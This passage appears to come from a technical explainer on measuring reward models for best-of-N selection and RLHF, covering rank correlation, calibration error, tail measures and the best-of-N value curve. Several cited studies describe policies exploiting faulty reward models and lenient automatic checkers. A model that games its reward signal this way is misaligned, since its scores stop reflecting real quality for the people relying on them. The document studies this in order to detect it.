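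Pairwise accuracy also depends on whether the responses come from one policy or several. Some benchmarks take the rejected response from a smaller model, and a reward model may then succeed by recognizing the larger model's style. In best-of-N, all the candidates come from the same policy and are usually more alike. Range restriction therefore lowers pairwise accuracy too. Halving the spread of scores, which lowered r from 0.70 to 0.44 in the earlier example, lowers accuracy from 0.75 to about 0.65.

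Rank measures, like Pearson's r, can be computed across all prompts pooled together or within each prompt. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) computes accuracy, rho and tau for each query, then averages each measure across queries.

### Ranking responses and ranking whole models

A "Spearman correlation with human judgement" may describe a ranking of thousands of responses or a ranking of 20 language models by their average scores. One correlation can be high while the other is low.

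Averaging a reward model's scores over many responses reduces random error. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.30 with true outcomes, and one language model's responses are on average 0.2 standard deviations better than another's. If the reward model scores one random response from each, the better language model gets the higher score only 52% of the time. If it scores 1,000 responses from each, the better model gets the higher average 91% of the time.

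*Judging the Judges* (2025) reports on a challenge in which language models judged how relevant documents were to search queries. One group of submissions ranked the competing search systems almost as people did, with tau and rho both above 0.9, but their agreement with people on individual documents was only about 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a judge might be good enough for choosing a search system, but a reward model that weak on individual responses would work poorly for best-of-N.

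Averaging does not remove systematic error. If a reward model favours one language model's style, more responses only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Rankings of whole models also rest on few data points. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking from human votes. Two judges had a tau of 0.889 and two had 0.667, a difference of only four of the 36 pairs of systems. In the data that Thompson and colleagues examined, 14 translation systems formed 91 pairs, and 21 quality measures had only 11 distinct pairwise accuracies among them. The variance formula in Xu and colleagues implies that two unrelated rankings of 20 models have a rho between about −0.45 and 0.45 95% of the time. For rankings of 2,000 independent responses, the range is about ±0.04.

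Research on reward models adds a third kind of ranking, in which the items are the reward models themselves. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models and let each in turn supply the true outcomes for the others. In one of their results tables, the "Spearman" row is a statistic computed on five responses per prompt, while the "Spearman" column measures how well each statistic ranks the reward models by *policy regret*, the true outcome lost by optimizing the reward model instead of the true outcome. The value where the two meet, 0.66 for best-of-N, measures how useful rho is for comparing reward models, not how well any of them ranks responses.

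A ranking of whole language models is the right one to check when a developer uses average scores to decide which model to release.

### Giving more weight to the top

Rho, tau and pairwise accuracy drop as much when the reward model swaps the two worst responses as when it swaps the two best. This is a weakness because best-of-N returns one of the worst responses only if the reward model ranks it first.

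Suppose that a second reward model, Y, ranks the same five responses as the model in the first table, X, but in the order B, C, D, E, A. Both models misplace only response A, the third best, which X ranks first and Y ranks last. Each therefore orders two pairs incorrectly and has a tau of 0.60 and a rho of 0.70. But best-of-5 with X returns A, worth 6, while best-of-5 with Y returns B, worth 9.

Top-weighted measures separate the two:

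- *Normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) divides each response's true outcome by log₂(k + 1), where k is its rank by score, and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the sum for the perfect order. For X, the sum is 6/1 + 9/1.58 + 8/2 + 3/2.32 + 1/2.58 = 17.4. The perfect order gives 18.7, so NDCG is 0.93.
- *Rank-biased overlap* compares the top response in both rankings, then the top two, the top three and so on. It averages the shares in common, multiplying the weight by a constant p at each step down.
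- *Weighted tau* gives each pair a weight. In the version that Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, recommends, a pair with ranks i and j has weight 1/i + 1/j. Vigna computes it once with the ranks by score and once with the ranks by outcome, and averages the two.

| Measure | X (A ranked first) | Y (A ranked last) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
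| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| NDCG | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Weighted tau | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Tau and weighted tau can differ just as much in real data. Vigna ranked about four million pages of the English Wikipedia by several measures of how central they are in its network of links. Two of these measures, harmonic centrality and closeness, had a tau of 0.92 but a weighted tau of 0.28. One put the United States and the United Kingdom at the top, while the other put a rural district in Iran first. Tau was still high because the two measures agreed almost exactly on 89% of the pages.

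These results depend on the choice of weights, however. When Vigna made the weights decline more slowly, with the logarithm of the rank, the figure went back up to 0.91. In the example of X and Y, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases X's rank-biased overlap from 0.38 to 0.86 and Y's from 0.94 to 0.95. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) describes four more top-weighted correlations, so a figure is hard to interpret without its formula. For best-of-N, it makes sense to weight by score rank alone, because the score determines which response is returned. Weighted tau is then 0.38 for X and 0.78 for Y.

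NDCG depends on where the outcome scale has its zero. Adding ten to every true outcome raises X from 0.93 to 0.97 and Y from 0.98 to 0.99, even though the responses haven't changed. On the original scale, ranking the five responses in reverse order would still give 0.68, so a drop of a few hundredths can be serious.

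## Calibration error

Doubling every score changes none of the statistics described so far, but it changes the probabilities that the scores imply. A reward model is *calibrated* if those probabilities match the observed frequencies.

For a reward model trained on pairs, the predicted probability that one response beats the other is σ(score gap), as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model is calibrated, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the comparisons with a one-point gap. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) was an early attempt to evaluate reward models by their calibration.

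Other reward models output a probability of success. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one to score coding agents' attempts to fix software problems. The model takes the record of an attempt as input and outputs YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model is calibrated, 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 succeed.

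### Bins and squared errors

Few pairs have exactly the same gap, so the usual measure groups predictions into bins. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in bin) × |observed frequency − mean stated probability|.

Here are 1,000 invented pairs, binned by the stated probability that the higher-scoring response wins:

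| Stated probability | Pairs | Mean stated | Observed win rate | Distance | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 400 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.007 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.022.

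The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) splits the score into three terms:

Brier score = calibration loss + uncertainty − refinement.

Calibration loss is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Refinement measures how well the predictions separate likely events from unlikely ones. If every pair in the table has its bin's mean probability, the Brier score is 0.0028 (calibration loss) + 0.2315 (uncertainty) − 0.0078 (refinement) = 0.2265. Predicting 50% every time would give 0.25.

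ECE depends on the choice of bins and on the sample size. Chance pushes the observed frequency in each bin away from the true one, and these errors don't cancel because ECE adds up absolute distances. A perfectly calibrated reward model tested on 300 responses spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average. The model will therefore tend to look worse calibrated in months with fewer labels.

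Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first. If a monitor calculates calibration error from the predicted probability that this response wins, the outcome is always 1. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that only a model that predicts every preference with complete certainty can then reach zero error. A reward model that gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning on every pair, and is right 73% of the time, would have an ECE of 0.39 instead of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by counting every comparison twice, once in each order. Using the probability that the higher-scoring response wins, as in the table, also avoids the problem.

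### Calibrated but useless, useful but miscalibrated

Suppose responses that score one point higher than their alternatives win 73% of the time, as the reward model predicts. If someone doubles all the scores, the same pairs have a two-point gap and the model predicts 88%. The rankings don't change, but calibration is now off by 15 percentage points on those pairs.

A reward model can also have a lower calibration error than another but be worse at ranking responses. If 40% of responses are correct, a model that scores every response 0.40 has zero calibration error but cannot rank them. A model that scores every correct response 0.90 and every incorrect one 0.80 ranks them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.52. The constant model also has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.24 compared with 0.39. Only the Brier score's refinement term reflects the difference in ranking. It is zero for the constant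 model and 0.24, the maximum, for the perfect ranker.

Miscalibration of this kind is easy to correct. *WildReward* (2026) uses a standard method called Platt scaling, which replaces σ(gap) with σ(a × gap + b). It fits a and b on half of the test data and measures calibration on the other half. If someone has doubled the scores, setting a = 0.5 restores the original gaps, but this kind of rescaling cannot fix a reward model that ranks poorly.

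Reward models that rank more accurately are often better calibrated too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three models on RewardBench, and as accuracy rises from 70% to 81% to 91%, ECE falls from 0.27 to 0.11 to 0.05. ECE can therefore look like a good guide to ranking across a set of models, even though it doesn't measure ranking.

### Why best-of-N is indifferent

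Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so miscalibration that preserves the order does not affect it. An experiment by Shum and colleagues comes close to showing this with real reward models. They varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data from 2:1 to 1:8, then used each reward model to pick the best of 32 attempts at each of 500 programming problems. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, ECE ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, but the chosen attempts solved between 69.4% and 71.8% of the problems. The worst-calibrated model reached 70.6% and the best-calibrated 71.0%. The model with the highest success rate had an ECE of 0.299.

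Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does respond to the size of the scores. Doubling them has the same effect on the objective as halving λ, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that improved best-of-N by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning went smoothly with the first but became unstable and collapsed with the second. The first was three times better calibrated by ECE. It was also 9.5 percentage points more likely to score a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in training was due to calibration.

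### Decisions that do depend on it

A developer who accepts every output above a fixed score needs to know how good outputs at that score are. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested process reward models, which estimate partway through a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. The reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success, and the overestimate was larger when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore let through more failures after a switch to harder problems, even if the reward model stayed the same.

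Calibration also matters when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose response A beats response B by 1 point on helpfulness and loses by 1.5 points on harmlessness. B's total is then half a point higher. If the helpfulness scores double, A's total is half a point higher, even though each reward model still ranks the two responses the same way.

Suppose a team sends a pair to a human annotator whenever the stated probability for the higher-scoring response is below 75%, which means a gap of less than 1.1 points. If the scores double, the team sends only pairs whose original gap was below 0.55, where the reward model is right up to 63% of the time. The annotator no longer sees the pairs on which it is right 63% to 75% of the time.

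Comparing scores across prompts requires calibrated success probabilities. Calibration on pairs is not enough, because it doesn't determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores. *InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibrated" in another sense, where each score equals the response's rank among responses to the same prompt. It scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the scores for most prompts clearly departed from this standard, by differing amounts. A report of "calibration error" should therefore state which probability it compares with which outcome.

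### What the average hides

In the top bin of the 1,000-pair table, the reward model gives the higher-scoring response a 95% chance of winning, but that response wins only 60% of the time. Because the bin holds 2% of the pairs, it adds only 0.007 to the ECE. The total ECE is 0.022, below the limit of 0.05 that *RewardUQ* used to screen models for reasonable calibration.

Optimization moves outputs towards high scores, which can raise the ECE even if the relation between score and outcome stays the same. If half of all pairs ended up in the top bin and every bin kept its observed win rate, the ECE would rise from 0.022 to 0.18. For anyone about to optimize, the distance in the top bin is more useful than the ECE, though 20 pairs are too few to estimate it well.

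ECE also discards the direction of the error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against automatic checkers with different faults. The model exploited checkers that erred towards acceptance, while those that erred towards rejection only weakened the training signal. The evidence is limited to this one model and a narrow family of tasks, and some conditions were run only once. Still, keeping the sign takes no extra work, and optimization can exploit overestimates at the top of the score range.

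### Anthropic's reward models in 2022

Researchers noticed early that a reward model could be well calibrated on ordinary responses and fail at high scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) plots how often Anthropic's reward models agreed with crowdworkers against the gap between two responses' scores. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, being right more often than their score gaps implied. The paper concludes that the scores could be trusted as probabilities, at least for responses like those in the training data.

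Bai and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, and accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Some of that fall would occur even with perfect calibration, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. But they also point to a shortage of very good responses in the training data. On a separate test, their largest reward model was confidently wrong on three pairs, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

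The team split the comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each, so that they could check whether a policy was exploiting its reward model without paying for new human judgements. They trained the policy against the first model and used the second only to score the results. Reward scores have no natural zero, so they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of responses. The two models agreed early in training, but after about 150,000 samples the first gave the policy higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust. A widening gap is a useful warning, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward model, because two models trained on similar data can share a flaw.

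In a more direct test, crowdworkers compared versions of the policy from different points in training. The reward model's scores predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed, in significant part because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used in training. Score gaps that are each calibrated also may not be accurate when added together. If B scores two points above A and C scores two points above B, the formula gives C a 98% chance of beating A, but the true chance may well be lower. However, using only which response the reward model preferred, instead of the score gaps, made little difference, so rescaling the scores would probably not have solved the problem. To address it, the team collected new comparisons from the latest policies and retrained the reward model roughly every week.

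### Where preference scores stopped tracking win rates

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tracked calibration during reinforcement learning. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model that ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. At ten points in each run, they compared the policy's responses to 256 test prompts with the starting model's. The reward model's preference score was σ(score of new response − score of starting model's response), and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which response was better.

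At first the preference score tracked the judged win rate. Above about 0.8 the relation weakened, and a higher score no longer reliably meant better responses. That threshold is specific to this reward model and this judge, so another team would have to find its own. The judge is also a proxy. In a separate check of 200 comparisons, two of the researchers each agreed with a different AI judge about 75% of the time.

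Fu and colleagues then used the preference score itself as the reward. For any one prompt, it ranks responses in the same order as the raw score, but it can't exceed 1, so the policy gains little from pushing an already high score higher. After one pass through the training data, the policy trained on raw scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1% against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 70.8% for the policy trained on preference scores. Any rank statistic computed within prompts would have been the same for both rewards.

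Calibration may not fully explain that result. The researchers also say that limiting the reward's size stabilized the critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward during training. With Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the four base models they tried, training on raw scores did not collapse, and the bounded reward helped little.

### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Best-of-N involves more than two responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula extends to that case. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that response i is the best of a group is

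e^(r_i) / (sum of e^(r_j) over all responses in the group),

where r_i is its score. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 have probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, used this model to measure *top-1 calibration*, which asks whether responses given a 60% chance of being the best are in fact the best 60% of the time. They tested reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They pooled the predictions for all four responses, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and computed the ECE. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several answers can be correct.

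Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, and the ranking by ECE correlated strongly but imperfectly with the overall leaderboard. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small error can make a response entirely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

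Some of the mismatch may come from the scale of the scores, since doubling them changes a model's ECE but not its place on the leaderboard. A model that gave all four responses the same score would assign each a 25% chance and have an ECE of zero. Top-1 calibration also includes the low probabilities given to the losing responses, which is a bigger problem in larger groups. With 32 candidates, the average probability is only 3%, so most gaps between predicted and observed win rates are small whether or not the model is calibrated. Thies and colleagues did not test whether better calibration leads to better policies. Wen and colleagues compared calibration error with policy regret and found only a weak link.

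## Accuracy among the top-scoring outputs

Best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring response, so most of the pairs and bins used in the earlier statistics contain responses that no user will see. A developer can instead measure how good the top-scoring responses are.

### Five measures on one pool

Here are six invented responses to one prompt, in order of score:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F |
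|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| True outcome | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |

The reward model ranks the first five outputs correctly but gives the highest score to F, which has the second-worst outcome. The average outcome is 5, and pairwise accuracy is 0.73 (11 of 15 pairs).

The *top-scoring slice* is a chosen fraction of the responses, taken from the highest score down. If the slice is the top half, it contains D, E and F.

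| Measure | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true outcome in the slice | How good are the highest-scoring responses? | 6.33 |
| Tail excess | How much better are they than a random response? | +1.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy inside the slice | Are they in the right order? | 0.33 |
| Top-1 accuracy | How often is the highest-scoring response the best one? | 0 (a miss) |
| Best-of-N value, V(N) | How good is the response that best-of-N returns, on average? | 5.73 at N = 2, 3.00 at N = 6 |

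*Tail excess* is the mean true outcome in the top-scoring slice minus the mean over all responses. At zero, responses in the slice are on average no better than random ones, and below zero they are worse. In *Whether or Where?*, an audit of 65 combinations of task and reward model, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) computed it separately for each prompt. They subtracted the average outcome of all 32 responses from that of the four highest-scoring, then averaged the differences over prompts. A developer who filters one large pool of responses to many prompts should instead take the slice from the whole pool.

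The sign of the tail excess can depend on how many top-scoring outputs are included. In the example, tail excess is +1.33 for the top half and +1.00 for the top third, but −2.00 for F alone.

Pairwise accuracy inside the slice measures whether the reward model ranks the outputs correctly, not how good they are. If D, E and F were worth 1, 2 and 3, accuracy would be perfect even though the slice would be worse than the rest of the pool. Accuracy inside the slice also tends to be lower than overall accuracy, as Anthropic's team found, partly because high-scoring responses have similar scores.

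*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses top-1 accuracy for most of its benchmark. A reward model gets credit for a prompt if it scores the one correct response above the three incorrect ones, so random choice would succeed 25% of the time. The leading model when the paper was published was right on 97% of the safety prompts but only 66% of the prompts with a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter u. The responses came from 20 language models and some human writers, and the team had instructed some of the models to make mistakes. Top-1 accuracy on such a mixture may differ from accuracy on a single policy's outputs. The measure counts every miss equally, whether the chosen response is almost as good as the best or worthless.

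The best-of-N value has neither problem if all the responses come from the policy in use. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses per prompt from a single language model and checked each automatically for correctness. They then plotted the average correctness of the reward model's top choice among N responses, for every N from 1 to 32. They summarize the curve by its highest point, its value at N = 32, and its average squared distance from what a perfect selector would achieve. A gap between the highest point and the final value indicates overoptimization. However, they mostly discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct, so the curves describe prompts of medium difficulty rather than the usual mix of prompts.

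### The best-of-N identity

The *response curve* Q(u) is the average true outcome of responses at score quantile u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. This curve determines the best-of-N value completely. The derivation has five steps, and assumes that scores never tie:

1. Replace each score by its quantile. A random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because 30% of responses lie below quantile 0.30 by definition, and likewise for every other value.
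2. Sampling N responses therefore amounts to drawing N independent uniform numbers. Best-of-N returns the response with the largest.
3. The largest number is below u only if all N are below u, which has probability u^N.
4. The slope of u^N gives the probability density of the winner's quantile, N u^(N−1).
5. A winner at quantile u has an average true outcome of Q(u). The losing responses don't change this average, because the policy generated them independently. Weighting Q(u) by the density and adding up over all quantiles gives

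V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

If the outcome rises evenly from 0 to 1 with the score quantile, then Q(u) = u and the integral is N/(N + 1). This is 0.50 for a random response (N = 1), 0.80 for best-of-4 and 0.98 for best-of-64. For any reward model, N/(N + 1) is also the average score quantile of the highest-scoring response, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses it as the theoretical curve for plain best-of-N.

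Gui and colleagues describe the identity as standard and credit the approach to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the same integral for the simpler case where the score used for selection is itself the outcome of interest. The identity also holds for averages over many prompts if Q is averaged over the prompts at each quantile.

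### How wide a slice to watch

The weight N u^(N−1) is constant when N is 1 and concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. The highest-scoring of the N responses is in the top fraction δ of scores unless all N fall below that fraction, so the probability that it is in the top fraction is 1 − (1 − δ)^N.

| N | Winner's average quantile | From the top 10% | From the top 1% | From the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
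| 1 | 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | 0.996 | 100% | 92% | 23% |

The highest-scoring of N responses falls in the top 1% of scores 4% of the time at N = 4 and 47% of the time at N = 64. A test with four responses per prompt therefore reveals little about the top 1%, even if all four come from the policy in use.

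In best-of-N sampling with N of 4 or more, between 63% and 68% of winners come from the top 1/N of scores, and about 95% or more come from the top 3/N. It is therefore sensible to measure accuracy on roughly the top 1/N, which is the top quarter for best-of-4 and the top 1.6% for best-of-64. This range covers most winners without including many responses that rarely win.

Gui and colleagues show that if two response curves are identical except in the top fraction δ, their best-of-N values differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of the outcome. A defect in an unmonitored top 0.1% can therefore change the value of best-of-4 by at most 0.4% of the range, but the value of best-of-256 by up to 23%.

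### When more samples can hurt

Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can turn down only if Q turns down. When a developer adds one more response to a best-of-N sample, it replaces the old winner only if it has a higher score quantile. If Q never falls as u increases, the replacement is on average at least as good, so the extra response can't lower the expected outcome.

They also give the exact gain from the extra response. It passes quantile u if the old winner is below u, which has probability u^N, and the new response is above u, which has probability 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q with these weights gives

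V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight u^N (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1). When N is about 99, a bend in the response curve at the 99th percentile therefore affects the extra response more than an equal bend at any other percentile.

V(N) cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) also has at most one peak, so a developer can find the best budget by stopping at the first N where another response brings no gain. V(N) can have more than one turning point if Q does, contrary to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that it has at most one whatever the true outcome looks like. For example, suppose responses are worth 1 if their score quantile is between 0.3 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. Then V(N) is 0.60 at N = 1, 0.72 at N = 2, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Stopping at the first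 decline is therefore safe only if Q has a single peak.

Errors in a small slice of top-scoring outputs can be enough to make best-of-N selection do worse as N increases. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and set the score equal to the true outcome everywhere except in the top-scoring slice, where higher scores went with worse outcomes. As N increased, the average true outcome under best-of-N rose at first and then fell. When the fault affected only the top 5% of scores, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate did about 10% better than best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards.

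With K labelled responses per prompt, a developer can estimate V(N) for every N up to K. The second consequence that Gui and colleagues prove is that even a perfect estimate up to K would not rule out a fall beyond it. For any rising response curve, there is another that differs only in a tiny fraction at the top, gives almost the same V(N) up to K, and eventually brings best-of-N back to the level of a random choice.

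Suppose one output in 100,000 is worthless but gets a higher score than any good response. At N = 32, this lowers V(N) by at most 0.03% of the outcome range, and a sample of 1,000 prompts with 32 responses each would contain no such output 73% of the time. Yet at N = 100,000, best-of-N would return a worthless output 63% of the time. A curve that rises up to N = 32 therefore may not keep rising to N = 1,000.

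### Two meanings of "high-reward tail"

Researchers use "high-reward tail" for two different sets of responses. Gui and colleagues mean the responses that the reward model scores highest, whatever their true quality. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) mean the responses with the highest true outcomes, and they argue that overoptimization comes from failing to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. The two sets are identical if the reward model is perfect, but may have no responses in common if it is faulty.

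Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are worthless but get the highest scores. The other 99% have true outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. It therefore makes no ranking errors among the outputs with the best true outcomes, whether we take the best 1% or the best half. Its pairwise accuracy over all outputs is still about 98%. But best-of-64 returns a worthless output 47% of the time, because that is the probability that at least one of the 64 candidates is worthless.

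In this example V(N) = 0.99^N × N/(N + 1). It rises from 0.50 for a random response to 0.82 at N = 10, then falls to 0.52 at N = 64 and 0.08 at N = 256. Tail excess is −0.50 over the top 1% of scores, which reveals the fault, but +0.36 over the top 10%, because good responses there outnumber worthless ones by nine to one. The slice given by the 1/N rule can therefore be too wide. At N = 10 the rule gives the top 10%, yet V(N) has already stopped rising, because a severe fault in a tenth of that slice is enough to cancel the gain from extra samples. A developer should also check slices several times narrower than 1/N, as far as the number of labels allows.

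Zhang and colleagues analyse a different error pattern, in which the reward model correctly separates the best 10% of responses from the rest but ranks that 10% in reverse order. If true outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-64 returns a response worth 0.92 on average, compared with 0.98 under perfect ordering. As N grows, the average approaches 0.90, the lowest value in the top 10%. Tail excess is +0.45 whether or not the order is reversed, because the top 10% contains the same responses either way. Pairwise accuracy within the top 10% falls from 1 to 0, so it is the better measure for this fault.

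Zhang and colleagues treat the score as a function of the true outcome, so equally good responses always get equal scores. Their formula could describe a reward model that puts the worst 1% at the top, but among the patterns they work through, only a complete reversal of the order gives worthless responses the highest scores. We can therefore learn little from their results about the kind of fault in the 1% example, where the reward model ranks excellent responses perfectly but still returns bad ones.

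A reward model can also miss excellent responses by scoring them too low. If 1% of outputs are outstanding but get below-average scores, a set of 64 candidates includes at least one of them 47% of the time, but best-of-64 almost never returns it. The top-scoring outputs may show no sign of this problem, since none of them are bad. To find it, a developer has to label responses regardless of their scores, then check how the reward model ranked the best ones. Recovery, the share of the possible gain achieved, also falls when excellent responses go unselected.

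Measures computed on the responses that the reward model scores highest are the right ones for detecting bad responses that score too highly. Measures computed on the responses that are truly best help detect excellent responses that the reward model misses or ranks in the wrong order. Overrating bad responses can make best-of-N worse than random choice, while missing or misordering excellent ones mostly limits how much best-of-N can gain.

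A third use of "tail" refers to the scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, estimates how densely they cluster near the maximum, and uses that estimate to set how strongly to favour high-scoring candidates. The estimate needs no labels, but it doesn't measure whether the clustered responses are any good. Stretching the scores without changing their order can also change the estimate, even though best-of-N would return the same responses.

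### Computing the whole curve from one labelled pool

To measure best-of-N, researchers can label one pool of K responses per prompt and calculate what best-of-N would return on every possible subset of N responses. This takes much less work than simulating each N directly, which for best-of-64 means sampling 64 responses, labeling the winner and repeating the process many times. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a language model to answer questions with a web browser, used the pooled method because direct simulation needed too many samples at large N. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the version for answers that are either right or wrong.

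Number the K responses from the lowest score to the highest. Response j wins a subset of N if the subset contains it and the other N − 1 members all come from the j − 1 responses below it. There are C(j − 1, N − 1) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The total number of subsets is C(K, N), so the estimate is

V(N) = sum over j from N to K of [C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)] × outcome of response j.

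For the pool of six and N = 2, there are 15 possible pairs. F wins the five pairs that include it, E wins four, D three, C two and B one, while A never wins. The estimate is (5 × 3 + 4 × 9 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 4)/15 = 5.73. The rest of the curve follows in the same way:

| N | B (4) | C (5) | D (7) | E (9) | F (3) | V(N) | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
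| 2 | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 5/15 | 5.73 | 6.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/20 | 3/20 | 6/20 | 10/20 | 5.50 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 10/15 | 4.87 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.00 | 8.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 9.00 |

Each fraction is a response's chance of winning, and the number in brackets at the top of the column is that response's outcome. Response A, which has an outcome of 2, can win only when N = 1, and its chance is then 1/6. Best-of-2 gives the best result for this pool, and when N is 4 or more, best-of-N does worse than a random pick. The last column uses the same formula, but with the responses sorted by true outcome instead of score.

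The subsets must be drawn without replacement. Each subset of N is then as good a sample from the policy as N fresh responses, so the estimate is unbiased for every N up to K. If the same response could appear twice, a nominal best-of-6 would usually contain fewer than six different responses, and the estimate would describe a smaller N.

The estimate is least precise at the largest values of N. At N = 6 it depends only on output F, so mislabeling F would change it completely. Averaging over prompts solves this but requires many prompts. With 500 prompts and right-or-wrong outcomes, the standard error at N = K can be as large as 2.2 percentage points.

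When scores tie, Gui and colleagues replace each tied response's outcome with the average for the tied responses, which gives exactly the expected result of breaking ties at random. If E and F had the same score, each would count as 6, and V(6) would be 6 instead of 3.

The labels must also be independent of the scores used to pick the winner. If 16 responses are equally good and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point, the winning score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study judges that score each response several times. They show that if all of these scores are used to pick the winner, no method can in general get an unbiased estimate from them alone. Holding back at least one score per response, or scoring the winner once more, makes an unbiased estimate possible. This corrects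 for random noise but not for the judge's systematic errors, so a fresh score from the same judge estimates the average score it would give the winner, which may differ from the true outcome. *WebGPT* reduced this problem by ranking answers with one reward model and estimating their value with another, trained on separate data.

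## Cases where the statistics disagree

Two reward models can have the same correlation with true outcomes and the same pairwise accuracy but give different results under best-of-N selection. As N grows, true outcomes can keep improving with one model and get worse with the other, depending on where each model makes its errors.

### Three reward models that err in different places

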